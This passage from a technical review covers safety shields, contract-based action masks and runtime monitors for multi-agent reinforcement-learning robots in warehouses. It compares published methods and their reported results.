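A shield that always chooses the least disruptive correction may keep correcting the same robot, which then never gets its work done. To prevent this, Bharadwaj and colleagues define a fair shield. At the crossing, changing either robot's action is enough to prevent the crash. If such conflicts keep recurring, a fair shield must leave each robot's action alone infinitely often. This is a liveness property, so no finite log is enough to prove a violation. A shield could stop robot B in the first 1,000 conflicts and still be fair. A warehouse would need a version with a deadline, such as "no robot is corrected in more than three conflicts in a row". The group described how to compute fair shields but did not test any.

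The results are about computation. On a laptop, the two stages of synthesis together took:

| Case | Bound $b$ | States in the game | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two robots on a grid | 2 | 887 | 5 min |
| Two robots on a grid | 5 | 3,456 | 18 min |
| Three drones in a warehouse | 2 | 41,544 | 1 h 49 min |
| Three drones in a warehouse | 5 | about 750,000 | 3 h 43 min |

The simulated warehouse had two rows of shelves with 12 pick-up points each, and every drone chose from 17 precomputed flight paths. The group ran the shielded drones in a physics simulator but reported no collision counts with or without the shield.

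The inequality in the accepted manuscript's distance rule also appears to be reversed. The rule requires the closest distance between two flight paths to be at most the threshold, but according to the text it should be at least the threshold. This is probably a misprint, but a synthesis program given this rule would produce a shield that keeps the drones close together.

### Central and factored shields for learning teams

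ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) use shields during learning in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Their central shield is a post-shield for the whole team. When it replaces an unsafe joint action, it changes as few robots' actions as possible, in line with the counting cost. Each corrected robot receives a penalty in addition to its usual reward.

The group illustrates this with a blue and an orange robot in a corridor of six cells. The model keeps only the distance $d$ between them, which is negative when blue is on the left. The rule forbids $d = 0$ and any moves that make neighbouring robots collide or swap places. It does not explicitly forbid both robots from moving into the one cell between them when $d = -2$, but solving the game removes that action because it leads to $d = 0$. If blue stays at $d = -1$ and orange chooses to move left into it, the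 shield makes orange stay as well and gives it a penalty of 1.

For the experiments, two robots had to reach their targets on four grid maps. They earned 100 for arriving and lost 1 per move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting each other. They trained for 1,000 episodes with CQ-learning, in which a robot takes the other into account only where conflicts occur. The results are averages over ten training runs:

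| Map | Collisions, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, central shield | Reward, factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.40 | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 0.20 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 0.90 | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 0.30 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

There were no collisions with either kind of shield. The collision counts are probably totals over ten test episodes, because independent Q-learning, a simpler baseline, had 72.6 collisions on the SUNY map but an average reward of −160. That many collisions in a single episode would have lowered the reward by more than 2,000 points.

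The unshielded robots collided in only a few per cent of test episodes. The shield prevented those collisions without much effect on reward, except on the MIT map, where the central shield more than doubled it. Independent Q-learning without a shield reached an even higher reward on that map, 77.3, also without a collision, so some of the gain may reflect how badly CQ-learning did there.

The group also tried raising the penalty for collisions instead of using a shield. With independent Q-learning, none of the penalties they tried guaranteed that collisions would stop. On two maps, the robots learned to stop pursuing their targets to avoid the penalty.

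Synthesis of the central shield failed on these maps with more than two robots. Factored shielding divides the floor into blocks of cells, 3 by 3 in these experiments, and gives each block a shield that monitors whichever robots are inside. In the corridor, one shield could cover cells 1 to 3 and another cells 4 to 6. To drive from cell 4 to cell 3, a robot has to leave one shield and join the other. It moves only if both shields allow it, and otherwise stays in cell 4. The shield for cells 4 to 6 must therefore keep other robots out of cell 4 until the first has left.

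Factored shields made it possible to test four agents in a simulated open space. The agents learned with MADDPG, a deep-learning algorithm in which each agent also learns to predict the others' policies. Over 20,000 training episodes, the unshielded agents collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in a harder one where their paths crossed more, while the shielded agents never collided. However, the unshielded agents earned more reward on the harder task. The researchers also had to choose the blocks by hand for each environment.

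### Shields that split and merge

Fixed borders make robots wait needlessly. Suppose two robots drive in line and the leader is about to cross from one block into the next. The follower's shield has no information about whether the next block's shield will admit the leader, so it holds the follower back even if both moves are safe. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) removed the fixed borders.

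Each robot starts with its own shield, which covers every state the robot could reach in the next $k$ steps. At each step, a program groups the robots by position. If two robots come close, it merges their shields into one and solves a joint game for the pair. When they move apart, it splits the shield again. It also recomputes a shield when a robot is about to leave the covered states or when the $k$ steps run out. With $k = 3$, two robots driving towards the crossing from ten cells away would have separate shields. They would share one at (2,2) and separate again once both were past the crossing.

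Computing only $k$ steps ahead makes synthesis fast enough to run during operation, but $k$ must be large enough for the shield to avoid states with no safe action. At the crossing with $k = 1$, the game covers only the next step, so the shield lets both robots go from (2,2) and then has no safe action at (1,1). A robot that needs five steps to brake needs a shield computed at least five steps ahead. Xiao and colleagues prove that some shield covers every robot at every step, but they do not prove that each new shield will have a safe action.

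On grid maps with four robots, factored and dynamic shields both prevented all collisions during learning, and robots with dynamic shields reached their targets in fewer steps. The group then tested larger teams in an open space where agents have momentum and can brake. One comparison used control barrier functions, which limit each agent's movement so that a numerical safety margin never falls below zero. Another used only a penalty for collisions. In the task where agents spread out to separate landmarks, with MADDPG as the learner, the results were:

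| Agents | Reward, dynamic shields | Reward, barrier functions | Reward, penalty only | Collisions, penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −77 | −75 | −84 | 1.3 |
| 8 | −112 | −118 | −119 | 10.0 |
| 12 | −129 | −138 | −141 | 38.2 |

No collisions occurred with either the shields or the barrier functions. Xiao and colleagues interpret the growing gap in reward as evidence that their shields interfere less than barrier functions in large teams. This evidence is weak because the 9-point gap with twelve agents is no larger than the spread they report between test runs.

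### A predictive-control filter on real robots

All of these tests took place in simulation. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Behavior-Based Cooperative Navigation* (Dawood, Pan and colleagues, 2023; published in a robotics journal as Dawood and colleagues, 2025) also reports tests on physical robots. Three wheeled robots have to bring the centre of their formation to a target while keeping set distances from one another. No robot has an assigned place in the formation. Each one senses its surroundings by laser and receives the distance and direction of two neighbours, but the robots do not communicate.

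Each robot has a filter based on model predictive control, a method that plans a short sequence of actions with a model of the robot's motion, carries out the first action and then plans again. If $a_{\text{RL}}$ is the learner's action, the filter solves

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \ \|a_{\text{RL}} - a_0\|^2 + \sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\|a_k\|^2 + \sum_{k=0}^{T}\sum_{j} \left(e^{-d_{j,k}}\right)^2$$

The first term keeps the executed action $a_0$ close to the learner's choice, and the second favours gentle movements. The third penalises closeness to each neighbour and to the nearest obstacle, where $d_{j,k}$ is the predicted distance to each at step $k$. This penalty falls from 0.37 at half a metre to 0.02 at two metres. The group set the terms' relative weights by hand.

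This filter works as a post-shield but uses no temporal-logic rule or winning region. Its formula penalizes closeness without setting a strict limit on it, so the evidence for safety is the measured number of collisions.

The filter changed how the robots learned. Filtered robots brought their average error in formation below half a metre within 1,000 training episodes, while the same learner without a filter needed about 4,000. An episode ended as soon as a robot collided, so the unfiltered robots probably lost a lot of practice that way. The group then ran 1,000 simulated trials of each method with obstacles and 1,000 without:

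| Method | Reached, collided, timed out (no obstacles) | Reached, collided, timed out (obstacles) |
|---|---|---|
| Learner with filter | 99.5%, 0%, 0.5% | 96.2%, 0%, 3.8% |
| Same learner, filter off after training | 98.6%, 1.4%, 0% | 96.0%, 2.5%, 1.5% |
| MASAC, another learner, no filter | 58.0%, 8.9%, 33.1% | 51.8%, 26.3%, 21.9% |
| MASAC, retrained with filter | 67.7%, 0%, 32.3% | 60.3%, 0%, 39.7% |
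| Predictive control, no learning | 13.9%, 0%, 86.1% | 6.9%, 0%, 93.1% |

Predictive control prevented collisions in every reported test that used it, but without a good learner the robots mostly got stuck. With obstacles, the filter eliminated MASAC's 26.3% collision rate, but only about a third of those collisions became successes, and the rest became timeouts.

The group also tested real robots from five starting positions, twice each. The filtered robots reached the target every time without touching, while the MASAC robots averaged between 0.5 and 2.5 collisions. When the robots started face to face, the filtered team took 46 seconds, turning and moving off one after another. The MASAC team took 22 seconds, but its robots collided and kept driving while in contact. Ten runs are too few to rule out occasional collisions.

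The robots trained entirely in simulation, which took 25 hours. Dawood and colleagues estimate that the same training would take about 100 hours on real robots. When they ran an untrained, random policy on the real robots with the filter on, there were also no collisions. This suggests that the early, most erratic part of training could be safe on real robots.

### Hazards that the model omits

Like the York and Imperial methods, a shield protects only against hazards in its model. If the engineer does not know the floor at the crossing is wet, the shield lets both robots drive up to distance 1, then holds one back while the other enters. The waiting robot can then slide into the other robot.

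ElSayed-Aly and colleagues reply that a shield needs only a coarse model. For a search-and-rescue team, a low-resolution satellite image might be enough to compute one, and the robots can learn the details of the terrain themselves. A model that tracks only the distance between robots is easier to check than a complete simulator, but coarse models leave out details such as a wet patch.

Könighofer and colleagues show how to rely less on knowing what other agents will do. In one demonstration, the model treats a second drone as an opponent that tries to cause a crash, so the guarantee holds for any move the model allows that drone. The guarantee fails if the real drone can fly two cells per step and the modelled one only one. Assuming the worst about everything can also leave no safe start, as happened in the crossing when robots could slide at distance 2.

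Shields can also use a learned model. In their last experiment, Xiao and colleagues gave the shields no knowledge of how agents move. The shields instead used predictions from a neural network trained on 300,000 practice runs with random actions. The safety rate, which is the share of steps without a collision, stayed above 90% and fell by no more than 5 percentage points when the team grew from four to eight agents. A 90% rate still means a collision in one step out of ten, whereas the same shields allowed no collisions with a correct model. The agents also gathered their practice data without a shield, which a real fleet could not safely do. The group leaves the build-up of prediction errors over several steps to future work.

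A shield also needs a fallback for robots that end up outside the winning region, which is a sign that the model was wrong. Könighofer and colleagues suggest a fixed action such as braking, or the least risky action available. Either may limit the damage, but the shield can no longer guarantee safety.

### Growth with the size of the fleet

The game for a central shield contains every combination of robot positions, so it grows with the fleet as fast as the models in model checking do. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle models with billions of states. That is enough for only a handful of robots in RWARE's tiny warehouse.

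A factored shield for two robots in a 3 by 3 block has at most 81 combinations of positions, regardless of fleet size. A bigger warehouse needs more blocks but not bigger games. The drawback is that robots must wait at borders, which matters most where many robots pass. Dynamic shields reduce that waiting, but Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that if all agents gather in one place, their shields merge into a single central one. Warehouse robots gather at workstations all day, so the largest games would occur where traffic is heaviest.

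In *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2019) point out that shields computed at design time also require every agent to know the state of every other, and a robot that sees only one cell ahead does not have that information. They propose correcting behaviour at runtime, when the system detects a possible violation. Other researchers compute a separate shield for each robot or have robots agree on contracts about what each will do.

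The filters of Dawood and colleagues avoid the joint game altogether, since each robot considers only two neighbours and the nearest obstacle. The group tested the policy on larger teams without retraining, in 100 simulated episodes for each size:

| Robots | Reached the target | Timed out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99% | 1% |
| 4 | 97% | 3% |
| 5 | 91% | 9% |
| 6 | 79% | 21% |
| 7 | 76% | 24% |
| 8 | 70% | 30% |

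No team collided. Dawood and colleagues attribute the timeouts, which could block aisles in a warehouse, to the conservative filter. The policy had also been trained with at most three robots, so better training might prevent some of the timeouts.

### Dependence on correction

A shielded robot never experiences a crash, so it may never learn to avoid one. Suppose both robots at the crossing choose to go from (2,2) and a post-shield makes robot B wait. If the learning program credits the outcome to "go", the action B chose, it will rate "go" and "wait" equally in that state. B therefore won't learn to prefer "wait", and it will risk a collision as soon as someone switches off the shield.

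Two remedies are common. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action the robot actually carried out. This keeps the estimate for "wait" accurate, but the robot still learns nothing about what "go" would have done. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, and Dawood and colleagues, penalise a robot whenever the shield or filter changes its action. With a penalty of 1, the robot's estimate for "go" is 1 lower than for "wait", so it has a reason to choose "wait" itself.

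The penalty seems to work fairly well. In the navigation study, it shrank during training, which means the robots' own choices came closer to the filter's. When the filter was switched off after training, the robots collided in 1.4% of trials without obstacles and 2.5% of trials with them. The Imperial College agents, tested without their shield, also stayed within their limits on detection by cameras.

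The navigation robots had therefore learned to do most, but not all, of what the filter would have made them do. With obstacles, about 96% of trials succeeded whether the filter was on or off. The filter mainly turned the trained team's collisions into timeouts, which is better for a warehouse if someone can free a stuck robot. At 1,000 trips a day, a team without the filter would have about 14 collisions a day even on a floor without obstacles, so the filter would have to stay on.

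Dawood and colleagues did not report results for a team trained with the filter but without the penalty, so it is still unknown how much of this learning came from the penalty. That comparison would also show whether robots come to depend on correction when they are not penalized for it.

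## Splitting one safety rule among robots that decide separately

A central shield must receive every robot's intended action before any robot moves, which requires a fast and reliable connection at every step. A designer can avoid this requirement by giving each robot a mask, a list of the actions it may take in its current situation. Each robot chooses from its own mask without knowing what the others have chosen, so every combination of allowed actions has to be safe.

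### The action that independent masks lose

Adalat and colleagues illustrate their method, contract-based shielding, with an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. Only the joint action (1,1) is unsafe, and the team earns the most from (1,0). If each agent's mask allows only actions that are safe whatever the other agent does, the only joint action left is (0,0).

A promise by agent 2 always to choose 0 solves this. Agent 2's mask is still {0}, but agent 1's can now be {0,1}, and together they allow

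$$\{0,1\} \times \{0\} = \{(0,0),\ (1,0)\}$$

Both joint actions are safe, and the best one is available again. But the team loses (0,1), which it could keep only if agent 1 were restricted to action 0 instead. No pair of masks can allow both (1,0) and (0,1), because both masks would then have to contain 1, and the agents could choose the unsafe (1,1). One agent must therefore give up action 1, and which one should do so depends on the reward.

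### Dividing up a finished shield

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) presents an algorithm that turns a central shield into a separate shield for each robot. For each state, the algorithm first picks one safe joint action, which allows each robot a single action. It then tries to allow more actions, one at a time. It rejects an addition if any joint action that would become possible is unsafe, or if the robots could no longer work out the shield's next state from what they observe.

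In the two-agent example, suppose the algorithm starts from (0,0) and processes agent 1 first. It adds 1 to agent 1's mask and then rejects 1 for agent 2, so (1,0) remains allowed. If it processes agent 2 first, (0,1) remains allowed and (1,0) does not. Melcer and colleagues describe this as giving one agent "right of way". The algorithm chooses arbitrarily before any learning, so the choice cannot depend on which joint action yields more reward.

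The group tested two robots on the four grid maps that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues had used. The rule forbade the robots from sharing a cell or swapping places. Of the 25 joint actions in each state, the central shield allowed 23.30 on average and the split shield 22.07. The average loss is small because it occurs mainly in states where the robots are close together, but those states are common in a crowded aisle.

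They also tested agents with momentum, which had to brake in time. Some of these agents observed each other's relative position but not their speed. Each result below is an average over 10 training runs, or 50 for the momentum test:

| Test | Reward, central shield | Reward, split shield | Reward, no shield | Violations per 100 episodes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR map, fixed start | 90.4 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 12.3 |
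| Pentagon map, fixed start | 89.0 | 82.0 | 89.7 | 4.8 |
| Momentum, positions only, random start | 70.8 | 80.5 | 33.2 | 115.7 |

Neither kind of shield allowed a violation. Surprisingly, the split shield did better in the momentum test. In a later paper, the same group suggests that a central shield's corrections depend on things a robot cannot observe, so the robot sees an environment that seems to keep changing.

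The method still begins with a central shield, so it is no easier to apply to large fleets. It also requires all robots to observe the same safety information, such as their relative positions. Melcer and colleagues report writing several models of their environments with "subtle but serious bugs" before they had accurate ones.

### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, replace the central shield with a small shield for each agent, computed from the variables that the agent observes. They use assume-guarantee reasoning, which proves that each component meets a guarantee about its own behaviour, assuming that the others meet theirs.

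The main example is a line of ten cars. The front car drives at random, and each of the others observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. A car in the middle cannot guarantee this alone, because a car behind could hit it and leave it damaged and out of control. This problem goes away if the car behind guarantees never to hit it.

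The guarantees must be ordered so that agent $i$ assumes only those of agents 1 to $i-1$, and agent 1 assumes none. In the line of cars, agent 1 is the last car, which has nothing behind it. Brorholt and colleagues prove that the shields together enforce the global rule if each agent's shield keeps its guarantee under these assumptions and the shields always leave a joint action available.

Splitting the rule greatly reduces computation. For three cars, the group stopped computing a central shield after 12 hours, with less than 3% of the work done. When they reduced the maximum gap to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds. One separate shield for the full range of gaps took 6.5 seconds, and all nine controlled cars could use copies of it.

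The guarantees also simplify learning. Because they protect each car from being hit from behind, each depends only on traffic ahead, so the cars can learn one after another from the front. The goal was to minimize the sum of the gaps between cars. This "cascading" training reduced the sum to 26,435, compared with 71,871 for cars that chose at random from the permitted actions. The best policy from MAPPO, without a shield, reached 16,854, but the group found that its cars drove very close together and risked crashing.

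Brorholt and colleagues wrote the guarantees by hand and describe finding them as "an art". A fixed order is also a problem in a warehouse. For example, if robots drive around a one-way loop of aisles, each has another robot behind it, so none can serve as agent 1.

### Promises that support one another

Robots on a loop need circular promises, in which each relies on the next. Careless circular reasoning doesn't prove that the robots are safe, because "robot 1 is safe if robot 2 is, and robot 2 is safe if robot 1 is" remains true even after both have crashed. Adalat and colleagues allow circular promises but check all of them together.

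They call each agent's promise a local obligation, written $\varphi_i$. It is a safety formula about facts in that agent's own vocabulary. A contract is one obligation per agent, $\mathcal{C} = \langle \varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_n \rangle$. Each obligation becomes a monitor, and the contract product combines the monitors with the environment:

$$X = S \times Q_1 \times \dots \times Q_n$$

Here $S$ is the set of environment states and $Q_i$ is the set of states of agent $i$'s monitor. Each element of $X$ therefore records the environment state and whether any agent has broken a promise.

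Next, a program searches for the states from which masks can keep every promise forever. A rectangle is the set of joint actions that one non-empty mask per agent allows. The search starts with all states and repeatedly shrinks the set:

$$W_0 = X, \qquad W_{k+1} = \{\, x : \text{no promise is broken in } x \text{, and some rectangle at } x \text{ leads only into } W_k \,\}$$

When a pass removes no states, the program has found the greatest fixed point, the largest set of states within which the masks can always keep the robots. A contract is certified if its obligations together imply the global rule and the starting state is in this set.

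To see the masks that result, take robots A and B at the crossing from the shield discussion, now with a dry floor. B promises to stay out of the crossing until A is past it. A promises nothing. The promise implies that the two are never in the crossing together, and the search stops with these masks:

| Situation | A may | B may |
|---|---|---|
| Both just before the crossing | go or wait | wait |
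| A in the crossing, B before it | go or wait | wait |
| A past the crossing | go or wait | go or wait |

The second row has another safe rectangle, in which A must go and B may go or wait. The program cannot offer both rectangles, because then A could wait while B enters. It picks the rectangle with the most actions and breaks ties in a fixed order. Each robot receives its own side of the chosen rectangle as its mask.

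B's promise uses "weak until", which does not require that A ever gets past, so if A waits forever, B does too, and neither breaks the contract.

The promises depend on one another in a circle, but this does not invalidate the proof, because it works by induction over time steps. No robot has broken a promise at the start, and if none has by a given step, every joint action the masks allow keeps this true at the next step. On the one-way loop, no robot has hit another so far, and each can still choose an action that causes no collision in the next step. The masks enforce the promises, so the proof covers only robots whose masks are working. It would not cover a person in the aisle unless the model included one.

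A single safe joint action counts as a rectangle, so masks exist wherever a central shield for the same contract would have a safe joint action. Splitting the shield only leaves the team fewer joint actions to choose from. However, $X$ contains the states of the whole team, so the work of certification grows with the fleet, as it does in central synthesis. Brorholt and colleagues avoid that growth by working with each agent's few variables.

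### Three theorems

The first theorem, on circular soundness, covers a single contract. All of the contract's obligations and the global rule hold throughout a run if the contract is certified, the run begins in the contract's certified starting state, and every joint action comes from the masks.

The second theorem concerns reward. Let $\pi^*$ be a deterministic policy that chooses actions from the current state alone and earns the most reward of all safe policies. If some certified contract in the library allows every action that $\pi^*$ takes, then the best policy available under the library earns as much as $\pi^*$. This is close to true by definition, and the theorem does not show how to find such a contract, which is the difficult part.

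The third theorem covers the case where the team changes contracts. Every episode is safe if its contract is certified for the starting state, the masks stay on for the whole episode, and contracts change only when an episode ends and the environment resets. A simulator can be reset at any time, but a warehouse runs continuously, so operators would have to bring the fleet into a state that the new contract covers before switching to it.

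All three also require that each robot can compute its own mask. A mask depends on the state of the whole product, much of which a robot may not observe. Adalat and colleagues make being able to compute the mask a separate condition, local mask identifiability, and give each robot the information it needs as extra input.

### Choosing among certified contracts

Before training, a program lists candidate contracts and keeps the certified ones. During training, a multi-armed bandit chooses among them. This is a method for choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, and the name comes from slot machines. The team trains under one contract for a block of episodes, records its average return, and then takes the contract with the highest value of

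$$\hat\mu_{\mathcal{C}} + \beta \sqrt{\frac{\log\left(1 + \max\{1, \sum_{\mathcal{C}'} N_{\mathcal{C}'}\}\right)}{N_{\mathcal{C}}}}$$

Here $\hat\mu_{\mathcal{C}}$ is the contract's recent average return and $N_{\mathcal{C}}$ is the number of blocks it has governed. The second term is a bonus for contracts the team has seldom used. After each block, the bandit multiplies the old counts and returns by 0.95, because results from when the robots were less skilled become misleading.

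With a large library, these settings make the bonus very large. The train environment below has 337 certified contracts. If the team tries each once, the first contract's count has shrunk to $0.95^{336}$, or about 0.00000003, by the time the team tries the last. With $\beta = 1$, the first contract's bonus is then over 9,000, far more than two trains could earn in a 12-step episode. The bandit would keep cycling through the library almost regardless of reward. In the environment with the most certified contracts, Adalat and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0 to stop the bandit from repeatedly exploring contracts with low rewards.

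### Six environments

The group ran 15 algorithm variants: five ordinary learners, three with cost limits, five with other shields, and two, Contract-IPPO and Contract-IQL, with contracts. Each setting had three training runs of a million steps. The table gives the number of agents under control and the results of the search for contracts:

| Environment | Agents | Rule | Considered | Certified | Stricter than the rule |
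|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | 2 | keep each gap within limits | 12,001 | 22 | 1 |
| Connector | 2 | keep reserved routes clear | 4,097 | 81 | 1 |
| Flatland | 2 | no train becomes deadlocked | 4,097 | 337 | 2 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 2 | no failed attempt to collect food | 4,097 | 390 | 1 |
| Pressure Plate | 3 | a runner beyond a door can always get back | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| RWARE | 2 | no idle robot blocks a delivery | 1,369 | 16 | 0 |

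There are fewer distinct contracts to choose from than the large numbers suggest. Only 6 of the 847 certified contracts are stricter than the global rule, and the others are different ways of writing it. Equivalent contracts should also lead to the same masks, because the search finds the same safe situations and breaks ties in the same way. The searches also excluded "weak until", so no contract could contain a promise like B's at the crossing.

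The benefit of promises is clearest in Pressure Plate, where two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a runner crosses to a goal. Without promises, either holder might leave and trap the runner, so the ordinary shield keeps the runner out of the doorways. In the certified contract, the holders promise to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner may cross. The group limited the search to a single contract here, so this test demonstrates the benefit of the promise rather than the effectiveness of the search.

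In Flatland, two trains can meet on a single track, as two loaded robots can meet in an aisle. Ordinary separate shields exist for Flatland, Car Platoon and Level-Based Foraging. In all three, contract shielding earned higher returns than those shields and came close to Shielded-Joint-PPO, in which one network controls the whole team. The paper plots these returns but doesn't give final numbers. Since nearly all the certified contracts restate the rule, most of the gain probably comes from computing the masks jointly, not from the bandit.

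None of the 15 variants uses the decomposition algorithm of Melcer and colleagues, which also computes masks jointly, so the comparison does not show how much contracts improve on it. In Flatland, Contract-IPPO took about as long to train as ordinary shielded IPPO (1.04 hours versus 1.06), but these times exclude building the library.

### The queue-yield test in RWARE

The RWARE test used a small warehouse with one row of three shelf columns, each eight cells high. It had two robots, two open requests and 200 steps per episode. Each robot observed only the cells next to it.

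The rule is about blocking, not collision. A robot breaks it if it carries no shelf, stands in the cell directly ahead of a robot that is bringing a requested shelf to the queue, and is still there after both have acted. If $q_i$ means that robot $i$ did not do this in the latest step, the rule is

$$\mathsf{G}\,q_0 \wedge \mathsf{G}\,q_1$$

Neither robot may ever block the other in this way. RWARE's traffic rule already prevents two robots from occupying the same cell, so using a collision rule would have tested nothing.

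Independent masks fail here because whether the blocker gets out of the way can depend on what both robots do in the same step. Suppose that, in some position, driving on clears the way only if the carrier also drives, and turning helps only if the carrier waits. Neither action is then safe against everything the carrier might do, so the blocker's mask is empty. The masks in the two-agent example still allowed action 0, but an empty mask leaves a robot with no action to take, so the group could not run the ordinary separate shields in RWARE.

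Contract shielding succeeds because it chooses both masks together. If (drive, drive) is safe, it can give each robot a mask containing only "drive". This requires no promise beyond the safety rule, and none of the 16 certified contracts contains an additional promise. Because each robot's obligations can refer only to its own $q_i$, any obligation that implies "always $q_i$" and that the robot can keep is equivalent to "always $q_i$". The bandit therefore had only equivalent contracts to choose between, so the RWARE test is evidence for joint certification but not for contract selection.

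The rule also misses many of the things that go wrong in warehouses. It covers only blockers that aren't carrying a shelf, so two loaded robots could stand face to face for all 200 steps without breaking it. A fleet that never picks up a shelf also satisfies it. The return curves cover a million training steps, although robots in full-size RWARE usually need tens of millions. Contract-IPPO took 0.96 hours to train, compared with 0.90 for IPPO without a shield and 1.23 for Shielded-Joint-PPO.

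### Robots that observe different things

A robot that can see only nearby cells often cannot tell which of several states the team is in, so its mask must contain only actions that are safe in all of them. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) extended their earlier work to this case in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*.

In one of their examples, two robots must choose the same action in state $s_0$ and opposite actions in state $s_1$, but only robot 1 can tell the states apart. If the masks make robot 1 always choose $a_0$, robot 2 needs $a_0$ in $s_0$ and $a_1$ in $s_1$. Because it can't tell which state it is in, no action is safe for it in both. If the masks make robot 2 always choose $a_0$ instead, robot 1 can adapt its action to the state. The algorithm therefore cannot choose the masks for each state in isolation,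 because the better-informed robot has to be the one that adapts.

The method uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of constraints. The solver chooses one rectangle per state so that every observation has at least one action allowed in all the states that produce it. The method can fail to find a shield even when one exists, because the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

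For the hardest test, robots had to move at every step and could see only adjacent cells. Each had a flashlight that revealed the other robot within five cells for one step and then needed time to recharge. These are average rewards over ten training runs:

| Grid, recharge steps | Split shield | Split shield that remembers one step | Central shield | No shield (violations per 100 episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
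| 6 by 6, 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
| 6 by 6, 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |
| 10 by 10, 2 | −52.4 | 57.2 | 16.9 | 43.2 (6.9) |

On the small grid, the lack of communication hurt performance more when the robots spent longer unable to see each other. Remembering the previous step helped in all three cases, because a robot that has just seen the other can work out roughly where the other could be now.

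Yang and Yoshida (2026) make greater use of memory in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. A designer describes safe team behaviour in a small formal language. The expression $Sh.P$ means that the next state must belong to the set $Sh$, after which the process continues as $P$. The language also has loops and a choice that depends on the current state. A compiler turns the description into a machine that tracks the team's possible states and gives each robot a set of safe actions.

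The compiler then makes a local version for each robot. It tracks every situation that fits what the robot has observed so far and allows only actions that are permitted in all of them. In an extreme example, two robots have no sensors. The designer specifies a set of permitted states for each of three steps, and both robots reach their targets by following this timetable. PRISM computed a collision probability of zero, whatever policies the robots use.

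The group compared two descriptions on random small grids. The cautious one says only that the next state must be safe, so the compiler looks for actions that are safe in every state the team could be in. The flexible one has a separate branch for each combination of observations, so far fewer states have to agree. The robots chose at random from the actions they were allowed. With nine obstacles on a 4 by 4 grid, only seven cells were free:

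| Robots, viewing distance | Shield | Collided | No safe action left | All reached targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, any | none | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| 2, one cell | cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.5% |
| 2, one cell | flexible | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2, none | flexible | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3, any | none | 96.9% | 0% | 3.1% |
| 3, one cell | flexible | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3, two cells | flexible | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

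No shielded robots collided, but with three robots and a one-cell view, the flexible shield reached a point in 41.4% of trials where it couldn't guarantee that any action was safe, even standing still. The cautious shield never reached that point, mostly because it kept the robots in place.

Yang and Yoshida also trained two robots with Q-learning on a 3 by 3 grid. Training with the flexible shield, or adding it only after training, gave the highest share of successful trials without a collision. The collision rule only forbids robots from occupying the same cell, so they can still swap places.

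### What each robot has to know

These methods all work without messages between robots at each step, but they differ in what a robot has to observe and what someone has to prepare:

| Method | Prepared in advance | What a robot needs while driving |
|---|---|---|
| Melcer and colleagues, 2022 | a central shield | the same safety information as every other robot |
| Brorholt and colleagues | guarantees written by hand, in order | its own few variables, such as speed and gap |
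| Adalat and colleagues | a library of contracts certified on a model of the whole team | the active contract and enough of the team's state to find its mask |
| Melcer and colleagues, 2024 | a central shield and a list of what each robot can observe in each state | its own observation, sometimes with a short history |
| Yang and Yoshida | a formal description of safe team behaviour | its own observations since the start |

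Between training blocks, robots using contract shielding also have to agree on the next contract, and may exchange their average returns to choose it. All five methods require a correctly built model. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis) tries to learn a shield without a model or a written rule, but only where every robot can observe everything.

An RWARE robot with its standard one-cell view does not have the shared positions that the 2022 decomposition needs. It could get them from a central tracking system, but then it would depend on a connection again. With only its own view, it could use the 2024 decomposition or Yang and Yoshida's local shields. However, the tests of those methods used only two or three robots, and in Yang and Yoshida's three-robot tests, a one-cell view was often too small to guarantee that any action was safe.

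## Monitoring a trained fleet at work

Shields and masks depend on a model that someone prepares before the robots drive. A monitor checks the execution itself, so it can catch a failure that no model predicted, provided its rule covers that failure. But the two-state monitor for shared cells reports a crash only after it has happened. On a working floor, a monitor is more useful if it can check a move before the robot makes it, or warn of a failure a few seconds ahead.

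### A safety envelope for one learner

WiseML, a framework from 2019, places monitors between a single learning agent and its environment. Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues, in *A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, combine runtime verification with runtime enforcement in a loop:

1. A perception component turns the raw observation into facts, such as "water ahead" or "the light is off".
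2. The agent proposes an action.
3. A meta-monitor switches on the monitors that apply in this situation. The one for water runs only when the agent is near water.
4. Each active monitor checks whether the proposed action would break its rule.
5. If it would, the framework carries out a substitute that the designer has chosen, or asks the agent for another proposal.
6. The agent receives its usual reward, less a penalty for the attempt.

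For less serious rules, the designer can keep the penalty and let the action through.

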